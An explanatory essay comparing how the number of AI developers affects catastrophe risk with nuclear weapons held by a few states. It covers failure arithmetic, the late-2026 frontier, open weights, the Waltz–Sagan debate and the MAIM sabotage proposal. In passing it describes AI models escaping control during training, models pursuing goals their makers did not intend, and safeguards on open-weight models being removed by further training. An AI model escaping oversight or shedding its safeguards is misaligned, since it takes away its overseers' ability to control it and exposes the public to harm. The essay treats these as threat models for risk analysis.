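# How the number of AI developers affects the risk of catastrophe, compared with nuclear weapons held by a few leaders

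## What the number of actors changes

A few governments hold the world's nuclear weapons, and in each of them a leader or a small group decides on their use. By contrast, competing companies build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), several of them publish finished models for anyone to run, and the law still places few limits on them. As of 20 November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies were still proposals in California, and a federal minimum standard was still a bill.

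The contrast suggests that as more organisations become able to cause a catastrophe, catastrophes become more likely and more numerous. AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme of introductory courses, gives two reasons. One actor, even with good intentions, may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and many organisations may learn to build dangerous AI soon after the first one does. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly argue that when many actors have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation".

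Risk here can mean either the probability of at least one catastrophe in a given period or the expected number of catastrophes, which is the average count over many imagined repetitions of that period. More developers can raise both, but by different amounts. Some changes in how developers fail affect the probability but not the expected number.

### The arithmetic of separate chances

An actor here is a company, state or person that could cause a catastrophe through its own decision or mistake. Suppose there are *n* actors, each with a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Assume for now that their failures are independent, so one developer's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail.

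Each developer then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. Because the failures are independent, the chance that all of them get through is the product of the separate chances, (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case at least one has failed, so:

probability of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The expected number takes less work. Score each developer 1 if it fails during the year and 0 if it does not. Its average score is *p*, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

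expected number of catastrophes = *np*

The first formula holds only if the developers' failures are independent. The second derivation does not assume independence, so it holds however strongly the failures are correlated.

If each developer has a 5% risk of failure per year, two developers give a 9.75% chance of at least one failure in a year and an expected 0.1 failures. The 5% figure is assumed for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of the real risk. With ten developers, the chance rises to 40.1% and the expected number to 0.5. The expected number rises fivefold and the probability a little over fourfold, because some of the extra failures occur in years that already had one. With ten developers, about 8.6% of years would have two or more failures. For ten developers to pose the same risk as two, each would have to cut its yearly risk from 5% to about 1.0%.

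That last figure is the most useful one for the debate because it shows how much safer each developer would have to be to offset an increase in their number. If there were five times as many developers, each would have to be about five times as safe to keep the overall danger from rising, so making each only twice as safe would not be enough.

### When failures share a cause

Developers may not fail independently. A single fault or event, called a common cause, could make several of them fail together, for example if they all rely on the same flawed safety technique or the same piece of software.

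Suppose each developer's total risk is still 5% a year, but half of it comes from a shared event that has a 2.5% chance of occurring and would make every developer fail. Each developer's own risk is then about 2.56%, since 1 − (0.975 × 0.9744) is 5%. The probability that the shared event doesn't occur and none of the ten developers fails separately is 0.975 × 0.9744^10, or about 75.2%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 24.8%, compared with 40.1% when the risks are independent.

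The expected number of failures is still ten times 5%, or 0.5 a year. But the failures now happen in fewer years, with more in each, and on average half of them occur in the one year in forty when all ten developers fail at once.

| Developers, each with a 5% yearly risk | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two, independent | 9.75% | 0.1 |
| Two, half the risk shared | 7.4% | 0.1 |
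| Ten, independent | 40.1% | 0.5 |
| Ten, half the risk shared | 24.8% | 0.5 |
| Ten, all the risk shared | 5.0% | 0.5 |

Compared with independent faults, shared faults lower the risk of catastrophe if one failure is enough to cause it, but raise the risk if several developers must fail together. The table's middle column matters most in the first case. AI Safety Fundamentals also describes a slower route, in which many businesses, though a small portion of all businesses, deploy moderately capable AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and together cause humanity to lose control. Suppose a catastrophe needs three of the ten developers to fail in the same year. The chance is about 1.2% if their failures are independent and about 2.7% if half the risk is shared.

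### Disasters that can happen only once

Counting catastrophes makes sense only if the world can recover from them. A recoverable disaster causes grave harm but can happen more than once. After a terminal catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, there are no further catastrophes to count. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly define existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, and they include a permanent dystopia among them.

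For recoverable disasters, *np* is the average number of disasters per year. If each developer has a 5% chance of causing one each year, two developers would cause one disaster per decade on average, and ten would cause five. This assumes that a disaster doesn't affect later risk, but the first one might lead governments to halt development, or leave hospitals and power grids less able to cope with the next.

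The figure of five is meaningless for terminal catastrophes, because at most one can occur, so the expected number equals the probability. Extra developers change how soon the catastrophe is likely to come. The right measure of this is the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has yet occurred. In the independent example, the hazard is 9.75% a year with two developers and 40.1% with ten. The average wait is a little over ten years with two developers and two and a half years with ten.

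The total risk therefore depends on the number of developers multiplied by the number of years. Two developers running this risk for ten years face a 64% chance of catastrophe, and so do ten developers running it for two years, because both add up to twenty developer-years. AI Safety Fundamentals argues that the dangerous period begins when organisations know how to build powerful AI and ends soon after they learn to build it safely. If having more developers brought that end forward, the shorter period would offset some of the added yearly risk.

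### Where an extra developer enters the sum

The most obvious effect of adding developers is that there are more chances for something to go wrong. How much a new developer adds depends on its own level of risk, since real developers do not share one value of *p*. If nine developers each carry a 1% yearly risk and a tenth carries 20%, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 26.9%, and it would be 20% with the tenth developer alone. A count of developers does not show this difference. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that is eager to publish an AI system with biological research abilities. Even if every other team thinks this is too dangerous, the system is published, because the least risk-averse group decides.

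The number of rivals may also change how careful each of them is, so *p* may depend on *n*. AI Safety Fundamentals lists several reasons to expect less care. If the first to deploy takes most of the gains, the others have little to lose by cutting corners. Each developer gets the full benefit of its own deployment but bears only a small fraction of the global risk. A developer that expects a rival to deploy something worse has a reason to deploy first, even if it fully understands the danger. These arguments about incentives do not show how large the effect is. Researchers try to estimate it with mathematical race models, in which developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first.

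Ten developers can pose ten separate risks or something closer to one, depending on how closely their failures are linked. The overall risk also depends on whether others can respond to a failure. A developer still in control of its own systems might help detect or repair another's failure, but having more developers also means there are more places to watch, and a shared fault could disable the helpers too.

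The last effect instead raises the risk as the number of developers falls, because each one holds more power. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests mergers and joint research projects to reduce the number of organisations that can act alone, but acknowledges the worry that overly centralised development could lock in bad values or support an authoritarian government. A world with a single developer has the lowest possible *n* but offers the least protection against that developer's intentions.

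### Who counts as an actor

Who counts as an actor depends on the type of catastrophe. For a model that escapes human control during its training, the actors are the organisations that train such models. For an attack carried out with a model's help, they include everyone who can run a capable model without effective safeguards. Anyone who steals a model also counts (Hendrycks and colleagues include leaks and theft among the accidents to plan for), as does any government that can build such systems or direct their use.

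For some kinds of misuse, the actors include not only developers but also each customer they approve to use a model that is unavailable to the general public. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that it has vetted and to some business customers. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as the company's public flagship, but with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

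Each company also creates more than one risk of catastrophe a year. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news report, counted 44 major models that four companies released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Companies also run models they have not released. Using 44 as *n* in the formula would be wrong, because models from one company share staff, methods and often earlier versions. A company's yearly *p* has to cover everything it trains and runs that year, and a faster release schedule can raise *p* even if no new company enters the field.

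### The frontier in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability of the day. For convenience, this section counts a company as a frontier developer if its best public model scores within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. The index combines the results of nine evaluations in office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score.

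By that rule, there were three frontier developers in the second half of November 2026. Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at 62, five points above its predecessor, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

This count changes easily. In October, on the previous version of the same index, Anthropic scored 58, Meta 56, and OpenAI and Google 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, so the count was four. On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced several of the tests. Google's best model then scored eight points below the leader, and the same rule gave a count of two. Google's November release raised it to three. The count had changed twice in about six weeks, and the first change came from the new tests.

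Widening the margin to twenty points adds at least two companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* places the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, with Meta between it and the leader.

| Cut-off on the Intelligence Index | Companies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points, October, previous version | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Google | 4 |
| Within 5 points, 27 October, new version | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
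| Within 5 points, late November | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Within 20 points, late November | The same three, Meta, Moonshot | at least 5 |

Other measures rank the leading developers differently. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied at about 174 in late November on a capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many benchmarks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, concluded that the frontier was "a two-horse race". Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, had no OpenAI models in its overall top ten for 16 to 22 November, only models from Google, Meta and Anthropic. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) cautions that these votes record what users prefer and are not an absolute test of ability. They are therefore the weakest of the three guides to danger.

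Legislators have set their thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives these as 10^25 arithmetic operations in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York. More companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, whereas a cutoff five points below the leader rises as the leader improves.

None of these measures quite matches the definition of an actor, which is based on the ability to cause a particular harm. Developers' own safety assessments come closer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, yet Sol, the cheaper of the two, scores only 57 on the Intelligence Index. A model can evidently fall outside the five-point margin and still have the relevant capability.

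That is why it is worth looking further down the rankings, at developers who publish open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with the hardware run or alter a model. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) compared models from Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* adds the French company Mistral, and Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in November. These six and the three at the frontier make at least nine developers. Most of the six are far behind the frontier. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 33 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). They still belong in the count for any harm that a model of that level makes possible. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months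 on average in early 2026, so the list of such harms will grow.

Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and run the model without telling the company, so nobody can verify an upper limit on the number of people able to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the expected-number formula to such a group. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and the technology. If each of the 30,000 had a one in ten million chance of causing such a pandemic in a year (again an assumed figure), the yearly risk would be 0.3%. With a hundred times as many people, it would be 26%. The proportionality holds only if the additional people are as likely to cause a pandemic as the trained specialists. Someone who depends on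 an AI assistant may be much less likely to succeed, but a larger group may include a few people who are much more likely to try.

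## Nuclear weapons: what control by a few leaders did and did not prevent

Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. By contrast, nobody can count the people who hold copies of a published AI model. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. If this is because so few leaders control the weapons, AI's many separate developers are a reason for alarm. But luck may also have played a part, and people far below the leaders made several of the decisions that kept the weapons from being used.

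### How deterrence works

The usual explanation for the long nuclear peace is deterrence, and its most confident defender was the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) distinguishes defence, which discourages attackers by making an attack hard to carry out, from deterrence, which discourages them by threatening punishment. A country with a purely deterrent force cannot protect its cities, but it can threaten an aggressor with losses greater than anything the aggressor could gain.

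Some algebra, which Waltz does not use, shows why nuclear weapons are good at deterring attacks. Suppose an attacker hopes to gain *G*, would lose *L* if the victim struck back, and puts the chance of that at *q*. The attack is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *q* × *L*. If *L* is a hundred times as large as *G*, even a 2% chance of retaliation makes the expected loss twice the gain. In a conventional war, a losing country could expect limited damage at some distant date, so *q* had to be high to deter an attack. An attacker facing nuclear retaliation may lose its cities within hours, so even a small *q* can deter it. Waltz therefore thinks a few warheads are enough, and he calls American estimates of the necessary force absurdly high. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, had wanted the ability to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of its industry.

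A nuclear force meant to deter attack must meet three requirements. Some of the weapons must appear able to survive an attack. Their survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm. And it must be impossible to set them off by accident or without authority.

The victim also has to know whom to punish. If it can identify the attacker with probability *a*, the attacker's expected loss falls to *a* × *q* × *L*, and an attacker who is confident of staying anonymous has little to fear however large *L* is. Waltz dismisses the possibility of an anonymous nuclear strike because no leader could be sure of escaping detection. That is plausible with so few nuclear states, since there are few suspects. But he also imagines a nuclear-armed Libya that suffers retaliation for somebody else's anonymous attack, after the victim claims to have identified Libya as the culprit.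 Waltz takes this as a reason for Libya to behave well, but it is equally a case of retaliation against the wrong country.

Deterrence can lead a leader to choose peace after weighing the gain from attacking (*G*) against the expected loss from retaliation (*q* × *L*), but an accident doesn't involve that decision. Fear of retaliation can make people more careful in advance, but it may also make them act more hastily after a false alarm from a faulty computer.

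### From one rivalry to thirty-six

A war takes two sides, so the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war grows faster than the number of nuclear states. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* states. Two states make one pair, five make ten, and nine make 36, and a tenth state would add nine more.

If every pair of nuclear-armed states had a one in a thousand chance of nuclear war each year, and the chances were independent, the yearly risk would be 0.1% with two states and about 3.5% with nine. This overstates how much additional states raise the risk, because many of the 36 pairs have no quarrel. India and Pakistan plan for war with each other, as do the United States and Russia, but Britain and France do not.

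Waltz also preferred a world with two great powers because each knows who its enemy is and has to measure only one opponent's strength. With several great powers, alliances shift, and states misjudge the strength of opposing coalitions and the loyalty of their members. He thought wars usually resulted from this kind of miscalculation. He did not expect the spread of nuclear weapons to end the two-power world, since a great power also needs economic and political strength that most new nuclear states would lack. The Soviet Union broke up ten years later. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries differs from the Cold War in ways that theories of rational deterrence leave out.

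Additional nuclear states can also raise *q*. Waltz points out that a Soviet move in Europe risked retaliation from Britain and France as well as the United States. This complicated Soviet calculations but also gave Moscow more reason for caution.

### Why Waltz expected caution

Waltz describes the standard case against proliferation: each new nuclear state adds a separate chance that someone will fire a weapon in anger or by accident, so more nuclear states are worse. He objects, in effect, that the chance per state does not stay fixed. He argues that a government that acquires nuclear weapons becomes a possible target for other nuclear states, so it acts more cautiously. It also has less reason to fear invasion or to fight for territory as a buffer, which lowers the risk of conventional war too.

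Waltz answers the worry about reckless rulers with the examples of Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya. Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as British troops seemed likely to arrive. Qaddafi's forces exchanged air raids with Egypt in 1977, and he then accepted mediation. These examples show that violent rulers care about consequences, but they don't show what such rulers would do with a nuclear weapon, since neither man had one. China, which did have nuclear weapons, is a better test. Many people had feared that it would act recklessly once it had them, but Waltz could point to 17 years in which it had not.

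Waltz isn't worried about small arsenals, because an attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon at once. A poor country might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others guess at the total. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz also says that new nuclear states have "every incentive" to look after their weapons and avoid accidents, since a stray warhead would invite retaliation.

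He accepts that someone might use a nuclear weapon. If weak states did so, he writes, "the world will not end", and the great powers would have strong reasons to stay out. In the terms used here, he accepts some risk of recoverable disasters in exchange for a lower risk of war overall, and he treats the two great powers as the main source of terminal danger. He favours only a slow spread of nuclear weapons, which gives states time to learn, and thinks a rapid one might be destabilising.

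Nuclear weapons spread slowly. President Kennedy speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries would have the bomb by 1975. According to Waltz in *Waltz Responds*, the number instead peaked at ten, when some Soviet successor states inherited weapons, then fell to seven and later rose to nine. He attributes the slow spread to most countries feeling safe without nuclear weapons, and gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty no credit.

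### Why Sagan expected failures

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, agrees that no sane leader wants a nuclear war, but doubts that leaders' wishes determine what happens. According to the abstract of one of his articles, on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, rather than states and statesmen. In *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, Sagan draws on research about large organisations, which follow routines suited to past problems, have departments that pursue their own interests, and tend to learn only after something has gone wrong. He tests his theory mainly on the United States, which he regards as a hard case because its military is professional and under firm civilian control.

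Senior American officers argued for preventive war, an attack on a rival before it grows too strong, well after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. In 1950 President Truman dismissed Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the other Joint Chiefs of Staff against leaving the country's survival to "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". President Eisenhower also rejected preventive war. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. The Soviet military prepared for a possible strike on China's nuclear facilities in 1969, but the Politburo did not approve it.

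These episodes are the best evidence that control by a few leaders made war less likely. The decision belonged to the president rather than to the many generals, and the president said no. If each senior commander had been free to decide alone, the most alarmed of them might have started a war. The episodes also count against Waltz's claim that even a rudimentary enemy arsenal deters everyone. They show, too, how heavily this kind of control depends on the judgment of whoever is president.

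Sagan finds that armed forces neglect the safety of their own deterrent, too. The US Navy's leadership resisted the missile submarine, which became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, until its supporters inside the navy sought backing from an outside committee. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to its missile submarine base through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk and put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found and tapped the cable. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force had twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, but its dawn patrols landed at 7:30 every morning, and the Israelis attacked at 7:45.

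Sagan's account of accidents builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which covered nuclear power plants, chemical works and oil tankers. Perrow argues that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where events follow too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding backup devices can make such a system harder to understand and so create new ways for it to fail. Sagan adds office politics to this account. Commanders find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators learn not to report mistakes.

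Waltz had written that nuclear-armed states have never fought one another. *Sagan Responds* cites the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, in which more than a thousand soldiers died. Sagan's *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* records that both countries had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Sagan thinks Pakistan's generals sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir because they believed the bomb would protect them. Kargil refutes Waltz's claim, but the war stayed small and neither side used a nuclear weapon, which is roughly what he predicted for such conflicts. Sagan also warns that terrorists could steal a bomb. Waltz replies that terrorists are an annoyance and cannot tear a society apart, but this hardly addresses terrorists with a nuclear weapon, who are hard to deter with threats of retaliation because they have no cities to strike.

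*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of Sagan and Waltz's joint book, finds a gap in both arguments. If bad management is the only problem, as Sagan implies, then well-managed nuclear weapons should make the world safe, and Waltz would be right. But wars often have no clear attacker. In 1939 Hitler expected Britain to give way over Poland, and Britain hoped that he would. Two nuclear powers that trust in deterrence can both refuse to back down because each expects the other to. The advantage then goes to whichever side is willing to run the greater risk. On this account, a few rational leaders with perfectly secure weapons could still end up in a nuclear war.

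The historical record has not settled the debate between Waltz and Sagan, and Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, doubts that it could without several nuclear wars. He argues that nuclear weapons have both stabilising and destabilising effects. A theory that predicts correctly more often than its rival can still be a poor guide to policy if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars. Michael Krepon made the same point in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), where he wrote that Waltz has to be right every time while Sagan has to be right only once.

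### Who decided in the near-misses

Sagan's evidence on accidents includes three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine test missiles and then launched a tenth over the Pacific as scheduled. Nobody had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rewired their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. Someone altered the evidence during the later investigation, and higher authorities did not find out. On 28 October, North American air defence headquarters received a false report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape. The officers learned that the attack was not real only when no explosion occurred in Tampa.

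President Kennedy made none of these decisions. The launch officers at Malmstrom had made themselves actors, in the sense used here, without telling anyone.

On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member's later account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow, believed that war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff and an officer of equal rank, talked him out of it. Accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. The Soviet navy had sent four submarines with such torpedoes, so at least four captains had a nuclear weapon aboard and no reliable contact with Moscow.

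On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers at the same American air defence headquarters, and their screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Although technology had changed a great deal since the Tampa report, the mistake was much the same, with test data appearing on a screen meant to show real events.

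On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but he decided what to report to the people who could.

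Only the Norwegian case reached a head of state. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar picked up a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his military advisers for several minutes, until it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how serious the danger was. Of these cases, this one best fits the picture of a leader personally deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and Yeltsin had only minutes to decide.

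So although nine states have nuclear weapons, many more than nine people could have fired one or caused a leader to fire one. That number changed with the technology and the state of alert, and it can rise sharply in a crisis. Sagan reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein let officers fire chemical and biological missiles at Israel on their own authority if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On 28 January, an American air strike on an ammunition bunker near Basra caused such a large explosion that the Soviet and Israeli governments both asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

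More people can also make a launch less likely if all of them must agree to it. Suppose each of three officers has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting to fire. If any one of them can fire alone, the chance of a launch is about 27%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1%. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 worked like a veto. The 0.1% figure assumes that the officers judge independently, but three people looking at the same false screen may all make the same mistake. The nuclear states have spent decades using two-person rules and coded locks to move from systems where one person can fire alone towards systems where several must agree.

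### How likely is a nuclear war?

The long absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so at least two countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk of war had been 3% a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been about 10%, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%. The record is therefore compatible with a 1% annual risk, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

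Published estimates use other methods. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, multiplied a chain of probabilities. He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a major crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three such events leads to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Together these give a 0.02% to 0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year. The 6% is based on history, but the last two probabilities are judgments, and most of the range comes from uncertainty about them.

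In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. In a 2005 survey by the office of US Senator Richard Lugar, security specialists put the chance of any nuclear attack in the next ten years, including one by terrorists, at about 29% on average, but no such attack happened in that period.

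| Estimate | Event | As published | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 1% | about 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | about 0.24% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack within ten years | 29% | about 3.4% |

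Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differing definitions of the event, which range from a single terrorist bomb to a war between great powers. Estimates of the risk of a large war fall between about one in 5,000 and one in 200 a year. None of these estimates isolates the effect of the number of nuclear states, so they cannot show whether Waltz or Sagan is right about adding a tenth nuclear state.

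Conditions have also changed since most of these estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 12,240 warheads in January 2025, and that the United States and Russia held nearly 90% of them. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, although inspections had stopped years earlier. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025 and was adding roughly a hundred a year. As its arsenal grows, the one central rivalry that Waltz valued for its clarity is becoming three, among the United States, Russia and China.

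### Nine states and nine companies

At least nine companies build advanced AI, counting the developers of leading open-weight models, and nine states have nuclear weapons. For accidents, the comparison even looks favourable to AI, because each company is one possible source of a development failure, while the nine states are nine possible sources of accident and also form 36 pairs that could go to war. If AI is harder to keep safe, the reason must be something other than the number of organisations.

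Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that bombs and advanced AI models both need scarce inputs: highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and large numbers of specialised chips for a model. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But every additional bomb needs more fissile material, whereas a trained model can be copied for almost nothing. Scarcity therefore limits who can make a new frontier model, but not who can copy an old one. When Klyman and Piliero wrote, companies were already giving away many models just one generation behind the best, and anyone with such a model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further.

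Nuclear inspectors can also look for specific technical steps that separate a civilian programme from a weapons programme. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep them from doing either. AI has no such separation between civilian and weapons use, because the same model that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

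AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who controls it. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A president could dismiss General Anderson and overrule General Twining because both worked for him. No government has that authority over the staff of a private company, and none has a monopoly on AI chips or expertise.

Waltz's argument about incentives needs adjusting for AI companies. He trusts new nuclear states to look after their weapons because carelessness could lead to the destruction of their cities. A company that releases a dangerous model faces lawsuits and lost customers. In a terminal catastrophe its owners would die or lose everything along with everyone else, but that prospect won't restrain a company that thinks its own chance of causing disaster is near zero. Sagan's argument needs less adjustment.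 Perrow developed his theory of accidents by studying private industry, and the conflicts Sagan describes between safety and output or careers are familiar in large companies. Whether AI developers are as complex and tightly coupled as a missile force is an open question.

The most important difference is which disasters the threat of punishment can deter. A nuclear attack is usually a deliberate act by a state with territory, and its missiles leave a visible track. The AI disasters that cause most concern include a model escaping control during development, which nobody would have chosen, and an attack by someone using a downloaded copy. *G* and *L* play no part at the moment a model escapes. For an attack with a downloaded copy, *a* may be close to zero, and even a successful investigation may find only a few people with no valuable targets to strike. Retaliation against the company that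 trained the model would come too late and might punish a firm that had broken no law.

Sharing safety technology with a rival is one nuclear precedent that still applies to AI. American engineers shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without authority from arming a weapon. Klyman and Piliero suggest looking for an AI equivalent, a safety technology that each side would want its rivals to have. A company could use such a lock on a model it keeps on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, others can remove the lock.

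### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to rebuild deterrence for AI by making states responsible again. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to do this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They worry that a state might try to build AI far more capable than people in order to dominate other states. Success would leave its rivals at its mercy, and losing control of the AI could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it finishes, and the paper predicts that they could. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Because each state knows that its rivals can do this, it should be deterred from trying. The paper calls this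 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The proposal provides some of what AI lacks. Data centres are large, expensive and fixed in place, so saboteurs can target them. The few states able to build the most capable systems are easy to identify, even if many companies do the work. Sabotage also has an advantage over nuclear retaliation, because a state that would never destroy a city may be willing to corrupt a rival's computers. MAIM could also restrain a reckless project whose leaders do not believe in the danger, provided they fear sabotage.

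But Waltz defended deterrence through retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before a rival succeeds. That makes the sabotage a preventive strike, and Waltz was sceptical of those. He wrote that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made Arab states more determined to build nuclear weapons and more secretive about it. A strike that leaves the knowledge intact has to be repeated, and the risk rises each time. He found preventive strikes on states that already have nuclear weapons "hard to imagine". The United States and China, the two most likely parties to MAIM, both have nuclear weapons, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres may not be believable. Quieter sabotage is a more credible threat, but the damage is easier to repair.

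Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but there is no agreed sign that a training run has become a bid for dominance. A state that waits for proof may act too late, and one that acts on suspicion may start a conflict over an ordinary product. Progress can also come from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. MAIM requires rivals to be able to observe each other's projects, but the security companies use to protect their models from theft makes this harder. A government that expects sabotage may also hide its computers or hurry to finish first. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose clearer warnings, forms of inspection and data centres built away from cities. These would reduce the danger of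 misjudgment, but governments have not agreed on any of them.

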